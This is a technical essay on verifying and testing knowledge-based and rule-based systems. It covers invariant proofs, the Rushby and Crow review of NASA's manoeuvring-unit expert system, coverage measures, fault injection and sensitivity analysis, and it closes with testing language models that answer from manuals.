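*The Induction of Fault Diagnosis Systems from Qualitative Models* (Pearce, 1988) describes a program that simulated the failure of every component in a qualitative model, one at a time, and a learning algorithm that turned the results into diagnostic rules. The rules are complete and consistent with the model, and they correctly diagnose every component failure in it.

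The scores are weak evidence of how good either system was, because the test used only 14 faults. The two systems differed on four faults, all in favour of the generated one. If they were equally good, a result this one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. The generated system's perfect score rules out, at 99% confidence, only a failure rate above about 28% on similar faults. The score is even weaker evidence if the simulator that supplied the test faults shared assumptions with the model that supplied the rules, and Rushby does not say how independent they were.

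The study also cannot show that anomalies cause wrong diagnoses, because it covered only two systems, and they differed in size and method as well as in anomalies. To show that they do, researchers would have to trace the four missed faults to the seven problems, or repair those problems and run the tests again.

The study shows that this way of building a rule base is possible, and that it took less time for one real system. Its main attraction is that people can judge the completeness of a model more easily than that of a set of rules. An engineer who writes rules from memory may forget that couplings shear. If she lists the pump's parts from the drawings instead, she will probably include the coupling, and the program will then simulate its failure automatically. She could still leave out a way in which the coupling fails, such as slipping before it breaks. As Pearce says, validation then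 means making sure that the model behaves like the physical device. Rushby compares the model to source code and the rules to the compiled program, which few people would try to check line by line.

### Ontologies and knowledge graphs

An ontology can also be logically consistent at first but become inconsistent in use. A program called a reasoner checks whether all the statements in an ontology could be true together. Suppose an ontology includes the rules that every centrifugal pump has an impeller and no diaphragm pump has one, and someone mistakenly classifies the model K pump as both. The ontology is still consistent, because all its statements can be true as long as no model K pump exists. It becomes inconsistent when an operator records that the plant has one. Reasoners can find such mistakes earlier by listing the classes that can have no members, and developers should treat every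 class on the list as a probable error.

An inconsistent ontology is worse than a rule base with a conflict, because in standard logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. A mistake about one pump can therefore make every answer worthless, including answers about the reactor's valves, until somebody corrects the mistake.

*Towards the Deployment of Knowledge Based Systems in Safety-Critical Systems* (De-Grancey and Audouy, 2023) describes how engineers at the aerospace company Thales ran these checks for an airline crew assistant. The assistant is meant to notice when the destination airport becomes unreachable, explain why and suggest alternatives. During the flight, it adds the current situation to the ontology and uses the HermiT reasoner to check for consistency. A contradiction can therefore indicate a problem with either the flight's status or the knowledge base.

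The team cut an existing air-traffic ontology from 1,177 classes and 34,576 statements to 97 classes and 5,989 statements. They then wrote test situations by hand, put deliberate errors into some of them, and ran each test at least 100 times. The assistant always gave the same, expected answer. But its response time varied widely for every task except simple queries, and sometimes exceeded the one-second limit. De-Grancey and Audouy judged this unacceptable. They also noted that handwritten tests cannot cover every situation a flight might produce, and said they knew of no tool that could generate inconsistent situations automatically.

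For the most critical tasks, they would prefer a formal demonstration based on decidability. A logic is decidable if a program can answer every question in it in a finite time. That would rule out an endless search, but a finite time may be an hour, so the crew would still need a separate guarantee of an answer within a second.

Reasoners are also poor at detecting missing data. Most use the open-world assumption, under which an unrecorded fact may still be true. If an ontology requires every pump to have a maximum pressure and the entry for pump 7 has none, the reasoner infers that the pump has one that nobody recorded. This inference is valid, but it doesn't give the operator the number they need.

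For this reason, people who maintain knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, often use constraint checks as well. These checks are commonly written in SHACL, a language that the web standards body W3C adopted in 2017. A constraint checker reports the missing pressure as a violation. The two kinds of program also handle surplus data differently. Suppose every pump must have exactly one impeller, and the graph links pump 7 to impellers 12 and 15. A reasoner infers that 12 and 15 are two names for the same impeller, unless somebody has stated that they are different. A constraint checker reports that pump 7 has one impeller too many, which is more useful to a maintenance crew that has to order the right spare part.

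Like CHECK, a constraint checker that reads only the recorded facts misses contradictions that have yet to be derived from them. If the graph contains P, Q and R, which together imply both D and "not D", the checker will find nothing wrong until those two conclusions are recorded. The maintainers have to run the reasoner first and then check the facts it adds.

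## Proving safety properties of a rule base

A rule base can pass every check for anomalies and still cause a disaster. Suppose one of the pump program's rules opens the reactor's feed valve wider when cooling is about to fail. The rule contradicts nothing, so a checker that has no information about reactors will accept it. To exclude such errors, somebody has to state what must never happen and then show that the rules cannot cause it.

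In 1988 Rushby proposed using mathematical proof to show that a program cannot go badly wrong. He thought this may be feasible even where nobody can prove that the program's answers are right, and that it would cover some minimum competency requirements. For the air-load planner, a proof would show in advance that every plan keeps the aircraft in trim, although some plans might still be poor.

### States, invariants and induction

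The state of a rule-based program is everything it has stored at one moment. A rule fires when its conditions hold and the inference engine carries out its "then" part, which changes the state. An invariant is a statement that is true in every state the program can reach.

A program may be able to reach more states than anyone could list, so engineers prove an invariant by induction. They have to show two things:

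1. The invariant is true in the starting state.
2. For every rule, if the invariant is true before the rule fires, it is still true afterwards.

If the invariant holds in the initial state and every rule preserves it, each firing starts and ends in a safe state. No sequence of firings, however long, can then make the invariant false.

### Fifteen jars in a bag

Rushby demonstrates the method on a toy expert system for packing groceries, which he took from a textbook by Winston. The shop sells six items in three sizes, such as granola (large), bread (medium) and a jar of something called Glop (small). He uses three of the program's rules:

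1. At the large-items step, put a large item into a bag that is empty or holds only large items, if the bag is not full.
2. At the medium-items step, put a medium item into a bag that is empty or holds only medium items, if the bag is not full.
3. At the small-items step, put a small item into any bag that is not full.

Winston did not define "full", so Rushby defined a full bag as one that holds 6 large items, 12 medium items or 24 small ones. A bag may break at 30 lb, so the invariant is that every bag weighs less than that. Nobody has weighed each product, but the heaviest large item weighs 4 lb and the heaviest medium or small item weighs 2 lb.

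Every bag starts empty, so the invariant is true at the start. For each rule, the proof uses the worst case, in which the rule adds the heaviest item to the heaviest safe bag it could add to.

| Rule | Bag before firing | Item added | Bag after firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large items | 5 × 4 = 20 lb | 4 lb | 24 lb |
| Medium items | 11 × 2 = 22 lb | 2 lb | 24 lb |
| Small items | 14 × 2 = 28 lb | 2 lb | 30 lb |

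The rules for large and medium items are safe, but the rule for small items is not. The proof has to start from a safe bag, which must weigh less than 30 lb and so can hold at most 14 jars of 2 lb each. The rule would add a fifteenth jar, which may break the bag. If the bag did not break, the rule would keep adding jars until the bag contained 24 and weighed 48 lb.

The fault comes from defining "full" by the space items take up. A small item takes up a quarter as much space as a large one but can weigh half as much. A reviewer could easily miss this, because each rule looks sensible by itself.

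Rushby says that the shop needs either stronger bags or further conditions on the third rule. Stronger bags would have to hold 48 lb. Limiting each bag to 14 items is not enough, because the rule also adds jars to bags that hold other things, and four large items and seven jars already weigh 30 lb. If the rule puts jars only in bags of their own, with at most 14 in each, no bag of jars weighs more than 28 lb.

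After this repair, the engineer does not have to redo the proof for the other two rules, because they keep every safe bag safe whatever the third rule does. This is a considerable advantage over statistical testing, where any edit makes the old results unreliable. She must redo the whole proof only if she changes the invariant or something that all the rules share, such as the definition of "full".

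A proof can fail even when the program is safe. Suppose the program stores a running total of each bag's weight, and the invariant refers only to that total. A bag with five large items and a recorded weight of 29 lb satisfies the invariant, but adding the next item would break it. No such bag can exist, because five large items weigh at most 20 lb. The engineer has to add this fact to the invariant before the proof will succeed. An invariant that every rule preserves without such additions is called inductive.

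### How many tests the proof replaces

With six products, there are 6ʳ possible sequences of r items. Rushby adds these up for every order of up to 100 items and gets about 7.8 × 10⁷⁷ test cases. Running them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 10⁶¹ years.

This number overstates the testing needed, since it counts the same groceries in a different sequence as a new test. The three rules depend only on the sizes of the items, and there are 176,851 ways to choose up to 100 items in three sizes. If testers used the heaviest item of each size, a computer could run these tests quickly, though it might have to repeat some of them for different choices of bag. But testers who take this shortcut have to argue that product names and sequence make no difference, which means reasoning about the rules, as the proof does. The tests would also leave out an order of 101 items, which the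 proof covers.

### What the rule language must define

The grocery proof works because the meaning of the three rules is fairly obvious in English. A proof about rules in a programming language needs exact definitions of when a rule can fire, what it changes, which rule fires when several could, and whether the program ever stops. Rushby complained that the designers of expert system shells had paid little or no attention to this. He compared their notations to the programming languages of the 1960s, when people valued features and convenience more than a formal foundation. Even Prolog, whose rules look like sentences of logic, treats "not" differently from standard logic.

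Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, worked out definitions for a simplified version of CLIPS, a forward-chaining rule language. The state of a CLIPS program is a set of facts called its working memory. A rule can fire if working memory contains all the facts that the rule requires and none that it excludes. Firing deletes some facts and adds others:

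new memory = (old memory − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

The engine repeats this until no rule can fire or a rule orders it to halt.

When several rules can fire, CLIPS chooses between them using a "conflict resolution strategy". A rule that has just fired cannot fire again until its conditions change. Newly eligible rules go ahead of those that have been waiting. Programmers can also give a rule a priority number, called its salience. The order of any remaining ties is undefined. Rushby and Crow found this strategy very difficult to specify exactly, because it seemed to require a model of the core of the inference engine.

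They therefore considered what engineers could prove without the strategy. They call this "weak verification", and it establishes only what is true whichever rule the engine picks. The grocery proof is an example, because it checks each rule separately, regardless of order. Engineers can also use weak verification to prove transition properties, which compare the states before and after a single firing. An example for the pump program would be that no rule reopens the feed valve after the program has closed it.

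Weak verification generally cannot establish what a program will conclude. It also fails on safe programs that depend on the order in which rules fire, as ONCOCIN did with its default dose rule, because it must cover the case in which the default fires first.

To prove that a program stops, engineers look for a quantity that decreases with every rule firing and cannot decrease forever. In the grocery program, this is the number of items still to be packed. The safety proof doesn't need termination, since the program would not overload a bag even if it got stuck in a loop. Termination does matter for a diagnosis program, because a loop can prevent it from reporting a fault. Rushby and Crow found such a loop in a prototype for diagnosing faults in an astronaut's manoeuvring unit. If the controls switched on a thruster without any command, the program ran forever and missed the fault.

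### When firing order changes the result

Engineers might not need to know the firing order if they could show that every order leads to the same result. Mathematicians have a test for this in term rewriting, which calculates with rules that replace one expression with another, such as "replace x + 0 by x". A set of rewriting rules is confluent if, whenever two different rules could apply, both choices can still lead to the same result. For ordinary rewriting rules that always terminate, the Knuth-Bendix method can decide whether they are confluent by finding pairs of rules that could apply to overlapping parts of an expression and checking whether both choices can lead to the same result.

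Rushby and Crow treated CLIPS rules as rewriting rules that replace facts in working memory, and tried to adapt this test. Their small counterexample can be put in terms of the pump. Each rule deletes the fact on the left and adds the one on the right:

1. alarm → check motor
2. alarm → check shaft
3. check motor → alarm settled
4. check shaft, and no "shaft sensor off" → alarm settled

Only rules 1 and 2 compete for the same fact. If the alarm is the only fact in memory, both choices lead to "alarm settled", so the rules pass the test. But suppose memory also contains "shaft sensor off". The program settles the alarm if the engine picks rule 1, but if it picks rule 2, rule 4 can never fire and the program stops with the shaft check unfinished. The test misses this because the shaft sensor appears in neither rule 1 nor rule 2.

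Priorities cause the same difficulty. The pair tried to extend the test and failed, which refuted a conjecture they had made in an earlier report. They thought a practical test would probably require a language without excluded facts or conflict resolution, and that these features were probably too much to give up.

Rushby and Crow then tried to apply weak verification to the manoeuvring-unit program but could not, because its results depended on the order in which rules of equal priority fired. The engine generally ran those that came earlier in the file first, but the CLIPS documentation expressly did not guarantee this. With the testing rules first, the program flagged a controller as possibly faulty, tested its backup mode and correctly reported that the backup was faulty too. With the recovery rules first, it flagged the same controller but reported it as good without testing it. Rushby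 and Crow expected that a proof would have been relatively straightforward if the program had directly recorded which stage of the diagnosis it had reached, rather than representing each stage by a combination of other facts. Developers who want to prove something about a rule base later should therefore make each stage an explicit fact from the start.

### Recent proofs

Engineers now often leave such proofs to an automatic solver. They give it the opposite of the property they want to prove, and it searches for a case that satisfies this opposite. If no such case exists, the property holds. Otherwise, the engineers can run the case through the program. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) describes this method for rules that rate the feasibility of an attack based on the strengths of security controls, each scored from 0 to 3. The solver checks that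 every combination of strengths gets a rating, that the rules follow their declared priority, and that strengthening a control never raises the rating.

Fuzzy controllers are harder for a solver because a condition such as "the pressure is low" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, so many rules may contribute to one output. According to *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026), Arnett and colleagues dealt with this by converting a controller into polynomials. They used a solver to prove a property related to its stability, and later verified a fuzzy system that keeps a drone within a safety corridor. The paper's own program uses 333 fuzzy rules and 13 inputs to predict how long a jet engine will last. Its design would allow the same kind of proof, for instance that the prediction never exceeds a set maximum, but these properties have not yet been proved.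 *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) checks a fuzzy rule base of 12 rules for gaps, inconsistencies, cycles and redundancy, but does not prove a safety property.

*Verification of Configurable SRA Systems* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2026) verifies a much larger program, which decides for the Italian railway operator RFI whether maintenance workers may enter a line. Each type of object in the program has a list of if-then transitions, and the language specifies that the first one in the list whose condition holds fires. The objects may run in any order, and the proof covers every order. It also covers every permitted configuration of the system, so engineers at a new site only have to check that their configuration is permitted.

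The generated models had between 11,000 and 14,000 lines. The team proved 25 safety properties, each of which forbids authorisation when some input is unsafe. Twenty-one were already inductive, and the team extended the other four by hand. Proving the whole set took more than four and a half hours of computing with the older proof method and about eight minutes with the fastest new version.

These properties have to hold only at the end of each control cycle. This relaxation is sensible because the pump program, for example, is briefly in a state that a strict invariant would forbid after it records that cooling is about to fail and before it closes the feed valve. The railway program is also an easier case than the pump program, because signalling engineers designed its logic and railway engineers could state what it must never do without having to reconstruct an expert's judgement.

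Proofs about rational agents are smaller. A rational agent is a program that uses explicit plans to choose actions based on its stored "beliefs" and goals. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) uses one to stop an inspection robot in a nuclear store when an obstacle comes within 5 cm. The agent has a single plan, and the team proved one property of the agent with AJPF, a model checker that explores every possible run of a program. They also wrote three short proofs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof tool, to verify the logic of the component that passes commands to the wheels.

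Some researchers have gone beyond safety and proved that a planning program always works. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) describes language models that write a general plan for a whole class of problems, together with a proof that the plan is complete. The proof is then checked by Lean, a proof checker. The method succeeded in 12 of 13 common benchmark domains. Nobody has to trust the language model, because Lean rejects faulty proofs. But such proofs are possible only because the benchmarks define their actions and goals exactly, which people cannot do for most expert tasks.

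### The wrong property

A correct proof is of little use if the property does not express what people want. The grocery invariant would allow the program to put bottles on top of the bread. The robot was required to stop immediately, but AJPF cannot handle explicit timing, so Benjumea and colleagues proved that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. They acknowledge the timing weakness, but the property also covers only what the agent believes. The agent's plan orders a stop and then records "stopped" without checking the wheels, so the property could hold while the robot was still moving.

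A property can also hold only because the situation it covers never arises. The paper's printed code for the simulated environment generates the belief "stopped" at random but never the belief "too close". Unless the complete code generates "too close" somewhere else, the property holds for this reason. Engineers can check for this by deleting the stopping plan and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it is not evidence that the plan works.

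The best reply to this objection is that a property is much shorter than a rule base, so more people can check it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests translating properties into everyday language for people without mathematical training. In the railway project, the engineers who designed the system contributed four of the 25 properties. Involving more people helps with badly worded properties, but less with hazards that nobody thought of.

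### Sensors that misreport

The grocery proof fails if a jar weighs 3 lb, and a proof about the pump program may fail if a gauge sticks. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proves by induction that a robot will never carry out an irreversible action unless the action's preconditions are true, even if a language model or similar system plans the work and invents facts. The proof explicitly assumes that whatever the sensors record about the robot's surroundings is true. Engineers therefore don't have to verify a neural network, but they have to show that the sensors and the thresholds for accepting evidence are good enough.

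Once the rules are proven, engineers still have to trust the gauges that supply their inputs. This is an improvement, because engineers can test a gauge over its whole range and measure how often it fails, but it also limits what the proof can achieve. If a pump's gauges fail to show one cooling failure in 500, a valve function that relies on them cannot meet a target of one miss in 2,000, even if its rules are perfect.

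The diagnosis can also be wrong when the sensors are accurate, as when the coupling shears. The owners can avoid depending on the diagnosis by stating the property in terms of readings: whenever pressure and current are both low, the program closes the feed valve within 65 seconds. This would protect the reactor whether the cause was gas or a broken coupling, but it would also produce more false alarms.

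### An engine that does not match the model

Engineers often prove a property of a model of the program rather than of the program they run. Cimatti and colleagues leave it to future work to show that their models are equivalent to the deployed C code. In the robot, the component that passes commands to the wheels is written in Python, and the team wrote a separate Dafny version for the proof. They say the robot starts moving again when stop signals cease, but in the Dafny version a stop lasts until a message cancels it, so the proof doesn't cover how the robot restarts.

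Weak verification gives some protection against changes in the engine, because a property that holds for every firing order still holds if the engine breaks ties differently. Another approach is to check the real program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* points out that AJPF checks the same agent code that will run in operation, so engineers don't need to write a separate model of the agent, although they still have to simulate its surroundings.

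Engineers can also leave the engine unverified and require a certificate for each result. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) applies this to the claim that no plan can reach a given goal. If the goal is a dangerous state, the claim means that no sequence of the modelled actions leads there. The system reports "unsolvable" only if a separate, formally verified checker accepts the certificate. Supporting this one kind of claim took 43,000 lines of implementation and proofs, 23,000 of them written by hand.

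All these programs still run on other software. Benjumea and colleagues note that nobody had verified their robot's operating system to functional safety standards. They suggest a certified operating system, which would add complexity, or a verified program that runs directly on the hardware.

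## Testing a knowledge-based system

Engineers may be able to prove that the pump program closes the feed valve whenever pressure and current are both low, but they have to run it on examples to find out whether it can tell gas from a worn bearing. Supporting a claimed failure rate takes a known number of random tests, and most testers have far fewer cases. To check whether those cases reach every part of the program, they use coverage measures, such as the share of rules that the tests have exercised.

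### Rules, chains and faults

Rule coverage is the easiest to achieve. A single test with low pressure, low current and crackling makes all three pump rules fire, which gives 100% coverage, but this test is poor at revealing errors. If the engineer had typed 0.05 instead of 0.5 in rule 2, the certainty that the reactor is about to lose its cooling would drop only from 0.62 to 0.52, and a tester might not notice.

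Chain coverage requires testing each chain of rules that leads from the readings to a conclusion. The pump program has two chains, because rules 1 and 2 both lead to rule 3. A test with crackling alone should give 0.27, but with the typing error it gives 0.03, a difference testers would easily notice. In a large rule base, the number of chains can grow as fast as the number of questions in a backward search, and testers can test only some of them.

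Neither measure can reveal a missing rule. The pump program can score 100% on both even if no test includes a sheared coupling. To measure fault coverage, testers use design drawings or maintenance records to list the faults that could occur, then count how many the tests include. The list may also have gaps, but not necessarily the same ones as the rules. Fault coverage therefore matters most for a safety-critical system. Rule coverage remains useful as a check on the list. If no listed fault makes a rule fire, either the rule is unnecessary or the list lacks the fault the engineer wrote the rule for.

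Testers can also check how well their tests find errors by planting some in a copy of the rule base, for example by deleting a condition, and counting how many the tests detect. A low score suggests that the tests are inadequate, but a high score is less informative because planted errors tend to be simpler than the ones people make when they misunderstand how equipment such as a pump works.

### Why a path is hard to define

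Testers of conventional software often measure coverage of paths, the sequences of statements that a program can execute. The code determines which statement can follow which, whereas in a rule base the inference engine chooses the next rule. Ten rules that are all ready to fire and do not disable one another can fire in 3,628,800 orders. Most of these orders probably lead to the same result, so testing them all would be wasteful, but testers have no simple way to identify the exceptions.

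Researchers have tried to draw the possible paths as arrows between rules, and Rushby and Crow examined two such proposals. A group at Lockheed drew an arrow whenever a conclusion of one rule matched a condition of another. This produces some incorrect arrows. For example, if one rule concludes both "gas" and "shaft turning", and another requires "gas" but excludes "shaft turning", the method draws an arrow from the first rule to the second even though the first blocks the second. Kiper drew an arrow only if firing one rule would make the other ready to fire. This is more accurate, but the answer can depend on every rule that fired earlier, so there is no convenient way to compute it.

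Rushby and Crow proposed a compromise that leaves out the arrow between two rules if they contradict each other when read on their own. It is easy to compute but still includes paths the program can never take. When they applied it to part of a real program, it gave four possible paths and eight impossible ones, and somebody had to examine each of the eight in case it was an error.

A rule base can also perform a check without leaving a trace. Suppose the pump program checks a backup sensor with twelve rules, each firing on one kind of wrong reading. If the sensor is healthy, none of them fires. The list of fired rules is then the same whether the sensor passed the check or the engine skipped it. This is another reason to record each stage of a diagnosis as an explicit fact.

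### Injecting a fault into a model

Fault coverage requires cases with known answers, and nobody wants to shear a coupling on a working reactor to get one. Testers can use a simulation instead:

1. Choose a fault, such as a sheared coupling, and change the model of the plant accordingly.
2. Run the simulation and record what each instrument would show.
3. Feed those readings to the knowledge-based system.
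4. Compare its diagnosis with the chosen fault.

When a tester chooses a fault and simulates it in a model, no expert has to judge the system's answer, because the tester already knows the correct one. Pearce's two satellite systems were tested this way on 14 faults. A model with 40 possible faults needs 40 runs to test each fault alone and 780 more to test every pair, which a computer can easily manage.

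This is possible only where people understand the equipment well enough to predict how each fault will change the readings. They usually understand circuits, pumps and spacecraft that well, but rarely patients. There is also no reliable model of how an enemy pilot decides whether to switch on his radar. Even for the pump, somebody would have to guess how often an operator hears crackling when gas is present.

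The model must also include whatever reacts to the fault. Rushby and Crow describe a propellant leak that pushes a spacecraft off its heading. The automatic attitude control fires the opposing thrusters to compensate, so a monitor that checks only the attitude control detects no fault. The leak shows up as a larger than expected fall in tank pressure.

Simplified models can also lead a diagnostic system to report faults that don't exist. According to Rushby and Crow, such a system should detect every real fault that has a counterpart in its model, and every fault it reports should be real. They consider the second requirement harder to meet. For instance, NASA's manned manoeuvring unit, a backpack for flying outside a spacecraft, corrected small drifts by pulsing its thrusters for 10.6 milliseconds three times a second, which left them off about 97% of the time. A program that modelled them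 as continuously on would report a fault if it checked them between pulses. Injecting faults would never reveal this problem, so testers also need many runs without faults.

### Small changes that alter the action

In sensitivity analysis, testers change one thing slightly and see how much the output changes. Johnson found that systems built by trial and error often overreact to changes in the firing order, the input values or the constants stored in the rules. The constants in the pump program might be 4 bar, below which it counts pressure as low, and 0.60, the certainty of losing cooling at which it closes the feed valve.

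| Change | Certainty of losing cooling | Feed valve |
|---|---|---|
| None (pressure reads 3.99 bar) | 0.623 | Closes |
| Firing order: rule 3 runs before rule 2 and never again | 0.504 | Stays open |
| Input value: pressure reads 4.01 bar | 0.270 | Stays open |
| Stored constant: rule 1 has 0.65 instead of 0.7 | 0.598 | Stays open |

Johnson thought such a sensitivity pointed to likely errors and to values that have to be very accurate, but did not prove that there was an error. In the example, the dependence on firing order is a defect. The jump at 4 bar comes from a sharp cut-off that may be finer than the gauge can measure, and a gradual scale would remove it. The constant is harder to fix. The engineer chose 0.7 by judgement and could just as well have written 0.65, so the reactor's safety depends on a digit that nobody can justify. The owners could lower the threshold for closing the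 valve, but they would get more false alarms.

Changing one value at a time can miss problems that appear only when two values change together. If the engineer lowers only rule 1's factor to 0.68, or only rule 3's factor from 0.9 to 0.87, the valve still closes. If she lowers both, it stays open. In a base of 110 rules, testing every pair with slightly higher and slightly lower values takes about 24,000 runs, which is practical, but testing every combination of changes across all the rules is not.

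Johnson wanted the specification of any system that controls equipment to state the largest possible error in each input and the largest tolerable error in each output, so that engineers could show that the possible input errors never cause more than the tolerable output errors. NASA also funded a tool for sensitivity analysis at Worcester Polytechnic Institute. *Evidence flow graph methods for validation and verification of expert systems* describes how researchers translated rules into a graph and simulated it. In a simple rule base that contained errors, they found that the order of the input data or a small change in a critical parameter could affect the output. This shows that the method can find such problems, but not how well it works on a large rule base.

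### The manned manoeuvring unit

The manoeuvring unit had 24 gas thrusters, 12 on side A and 12 on side B. Each side had its own control electronics. The two controllers normally shared the work, but either could take over in a backup mode. If the backup failed, the astronaut had to call for rescue. Pilots dealt with faults by hand, which limited how NASA could use the unit. McDonnell Douglas therefore built a prototype expert system to handle faults automatically. The developers intended it only as a demonstration and had not tested it exhaustively. They nevertheless let Rushby and Crow have the code for a potentially critical review.

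The program compared the thrusters that a controller had switched on with those it should have switched on. For a positive pitch command, for example, side A should fire only thrusters B1 and F3. If the two sets differed, the program flagged that side as suspect, tested both sides in backup mode and selected one that worked. Of its 104 rules, 73 encoded the table of correct thruster settings, 14 handled recovery, 7 tested the tanks and thrusters, and 10 printed messages and ran the demonstration.

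Rushby and Crow left out the rudimentary tank tests and sorted the other possible inputs into eleven classes, using a method called "revealing subdomains". Ideally, the program handles either every member of a class correctly or none of them, so one test per class is enough. To check their classes, they wrote a test generator and ran thousands of cases in seven of them. They ran two to five cases in each of the other four, which mostly repeated the same situations with sides A and B exchanged.

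| Input | Classes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No command | 1 | Endless loop |
| Several commands at once | 1 | Accepted as normal, whatever the thrusters did |
| One command, no fault | 1 | Correct |
| One command and a fault; the suspected side works in backup mode but the other does not | 2 | Correct recovery, after a premature failure report |
| One command and a fault; all other combinations | 6 | Correct |

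The developers assumed that there would always be exactly one command. The program failed in both classes where this was false and recovered correctly in all the others. Testers who assumed the same would have found nothing worse than a premature message. Johnson had warned that tests of expected scenarios usually uncover only very obvious errors and do little to show that a system can cope with unexpected scenarios.

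A printed log records a case in which the pilot commanded a pitch and a downward movement together, and side A fired only one of the two thrusters it needed for the movement. Automatic attitude hold was also on while the gyroscopes were off, which made no sense. The program fired five rules and reported that both sides were on. It had no rules for two simultaneous commands, so it could not detect a fault, and it assumed the unit was healthy because it had detected none. Rushby and Crow call this an unanticipated failure mode. The attitude-hold setting might be rare, but the real unit allowed pilots to rotate and move at the same time, so the program could have missed faults during ordinary flying.

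### Eleven errors and a doubtful strategy

The review ends with a list of eleven implementation errors. The tests exposed three of them: the endless loop, the failure to report multiple commands and the premature report. Another was the dependence on rule order, which also caused Rushby and Crow's attempt at a proof to fail. They discovered it only by reordering the rules and facts, after an exhaustive study of the rules had failed to explain the program's behaviour.

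The other seven came from static analysis, some of it with a checking tool supplied with CLIPS:

- Four rules for rolls commanded by the gyroscopes required attitude hold to be off, while all the other gyroscope rules required it to be on.
- One fuel rule did not check the assumption that only one fault occurs at a time.
- Two different rules had the same name.
- One rule recorded "thruster" where the rest of the program used "thrusters".
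- The same rule had a misplaced hyphen in its failure report.
- The program recorded four facts that it never used.
- Names for similar things followed different conventions.

The error in the roll rules looks the most serious of these. With attitude hold on, as it should be, the rules for a positive roll could not fire, so the program would apparently miss a wrong thruster setting during that manoeuvre. One test per class would probably miss this error too. There are 18 possible single commands, and five chosen at random would leave out this one about three times in four. Rushby and Crow deliberately left wrong table entries out of their test classes, because static analysis can find them. The two methods complemented each other here, since proofreading had not explained the firing order.

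One of Rushby and Crow's strongest criticisms was that, after a fault, the program tested the suspected controller's backup mode first. They concluded from the unit's documentation that a controller that had failed in primary mode would almost certainly fail in backup mode too, so this test could fire the wrong thrusters with an astronaut attached. They thought it safer to switch to the other controller and try the suspected one only as a last resort. The test is not among the eleven errors because they had taken the program's own strategy as its specification, and the test followed that strategy.

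### An ordinary procedure written as rules

Rushby and Crow had hoped to study an expert system but concluded that they had been given "just a program". It performed a fixed sequence of checks and steps, using about ten stored facts to track its place, and did not search among possible explanations.

To test this conclusion, they rewrote it in BASIC, a simple conventional language. The new version took about 100 lines, while the corresponding 97 rules took 1,467. The comparison slightly favors BASIC, because some of its lines contain several statements and they had not verified the new version for every command. But the BASIC version did check for multiple commands and for movement commands in gyroscope mode, and printed an error message for each.

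CLIPS contributed to these errors. It had no procedures that a programmer could reuse with different values, so the developers had to write dozens of nearly identical rules, which made slips like the one in the roll rules easy to make. The developers also seem to have believed that earlier rules always fire first. This was reasonable because their version of CLIPS behaved that way, and ordinary testing on that version could not have corrected the belief. Rushby and Crow therefore recommended a testing mode in which CLIPS puts tied rules in random order. If one of two possible orders causes a failure, the chance that ten runs all miss it is about one in a thousand.

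Lockheed used the same program to try out EVA, the set of checking tools that succeeded CHECK. *Testing validation tools on CLIPS-based expert systems* describes the trial and says Lockheed developed EVA between 1986 and 1990 to work with any expert system shell. Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues say in *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems* that EVA is meant to check correctness, consistency and completeness. Such tools are well suited to finding errors like the four unused facts. The missing rules for multiple commands are harder to pick out, because a completeness checker would also report every healthy state of the backpack as a gap, as it would for the pump.

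The case shows that a program can give correct answers in thousands of tests while depending on behaviour that its language does not guarantee. This can happen in more places in a larger rule base, because more rules can be ready at once. But the case is one small prototype, so it cannot show how common such errors are in larger rule bases, and a system meant for actual flights would presumably have had more testing. The BASIC version also does not show that a program for real diagnosis, with uncertain evidence and competing explanations, would shrink by the same amount.

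Rushby and Crow estimated that a capable system for the real unit would need orders of magnitude more functionality, and they did not believe that any known technique could assure a CLIPS program of that complexity. They made this judgement in 1990, based largely on one unsuitable application. Their practical advice holds up better. They urged NASA to re-examine every rule-based program intended for critical use and ask whether it needed rules. They suspected that other NASA "expert systems" were also procedural, because many of the examples in the standard CLIPS textbook were.

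### Testing answers drawn from manuals

A language model that answers from the pump's manuals has no rules for testers to count. Testers usually score the search and the answer separately, checking whether the search found the passage that contains the answer and whether the retrieved passages support everything in the answer. If the answer is right but the search retrieved the wrong passage, the model probably relied on its training and may be wrong about the next pump.

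The older measures have counterparts for systems that answer from retrieved documents. Testers can count the passages that at least one test question depends on, and the questions that require two passages together, much as a chain of inference requires several rules. They can also inject faults into the documents. If a tester changes the maximum pressure in a copy of the manual from 16 bar to 61, she can check whether the system repeats the false figure, reports that another page contradicts it, or answers from its training instead of the manual. For sensitivity analysis, she can reword the question or shuffle the retrieved passages, which is similar to changing the order in which rules fire.

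Repeating each test matters more than it did for rule bases. CLIPS appeared to make the same choice every time, but many language models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. A system that answers a question correctly 80% of the time will usually pass a single test, but ten attempts would produce at least one wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten. Testers often use another language model to grade all these answers, but that model makes mistakes too, so people need to grade a sample themselves.

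The effects of an update are also harder to contain. Replacing one manual can change which passages the search returns for questions about other equipment, so testers have to rerun every test question, as they do when they replace the model.

Testers who write their questions from the manuals will produce only questions that the manuals answer. An operator with a failing pump may ask about a fault that no manual covers, so the test set should include such questions, with "the manuals do not cover this" as the correct answer.

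## Whether the knowledge is true and fit for the task

Suppose a contractor replaces the motor on the reactor's feed valve, and the valve now takes 40 seconds to close instead of 20. Nobody tells the engineer who maintains the pump program, which can still take up to 65 seconds to reach a conclusion. If it takes the full 65 seconds, the valve finishes closing 110 seconds after cooling fails, which is 20 seconds too late. A rule checker finds no error, because no rule contradicts another. The proof that the program sends its command within 65 seconds is still valid. The program even passes simulation if the simulator still models the old valve.

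This knowledge base is consistent and covers everything the task needs, but one of its statements is false. A knowledge base can also be true but incomplete. If the engineer corrects rule 1 so that it infers gas only when the shaft is turning, and adds nothing else, every rule may be true. But the program then draws no conclusion when the coupling shears, so it is not fit for predicting cooling failures.

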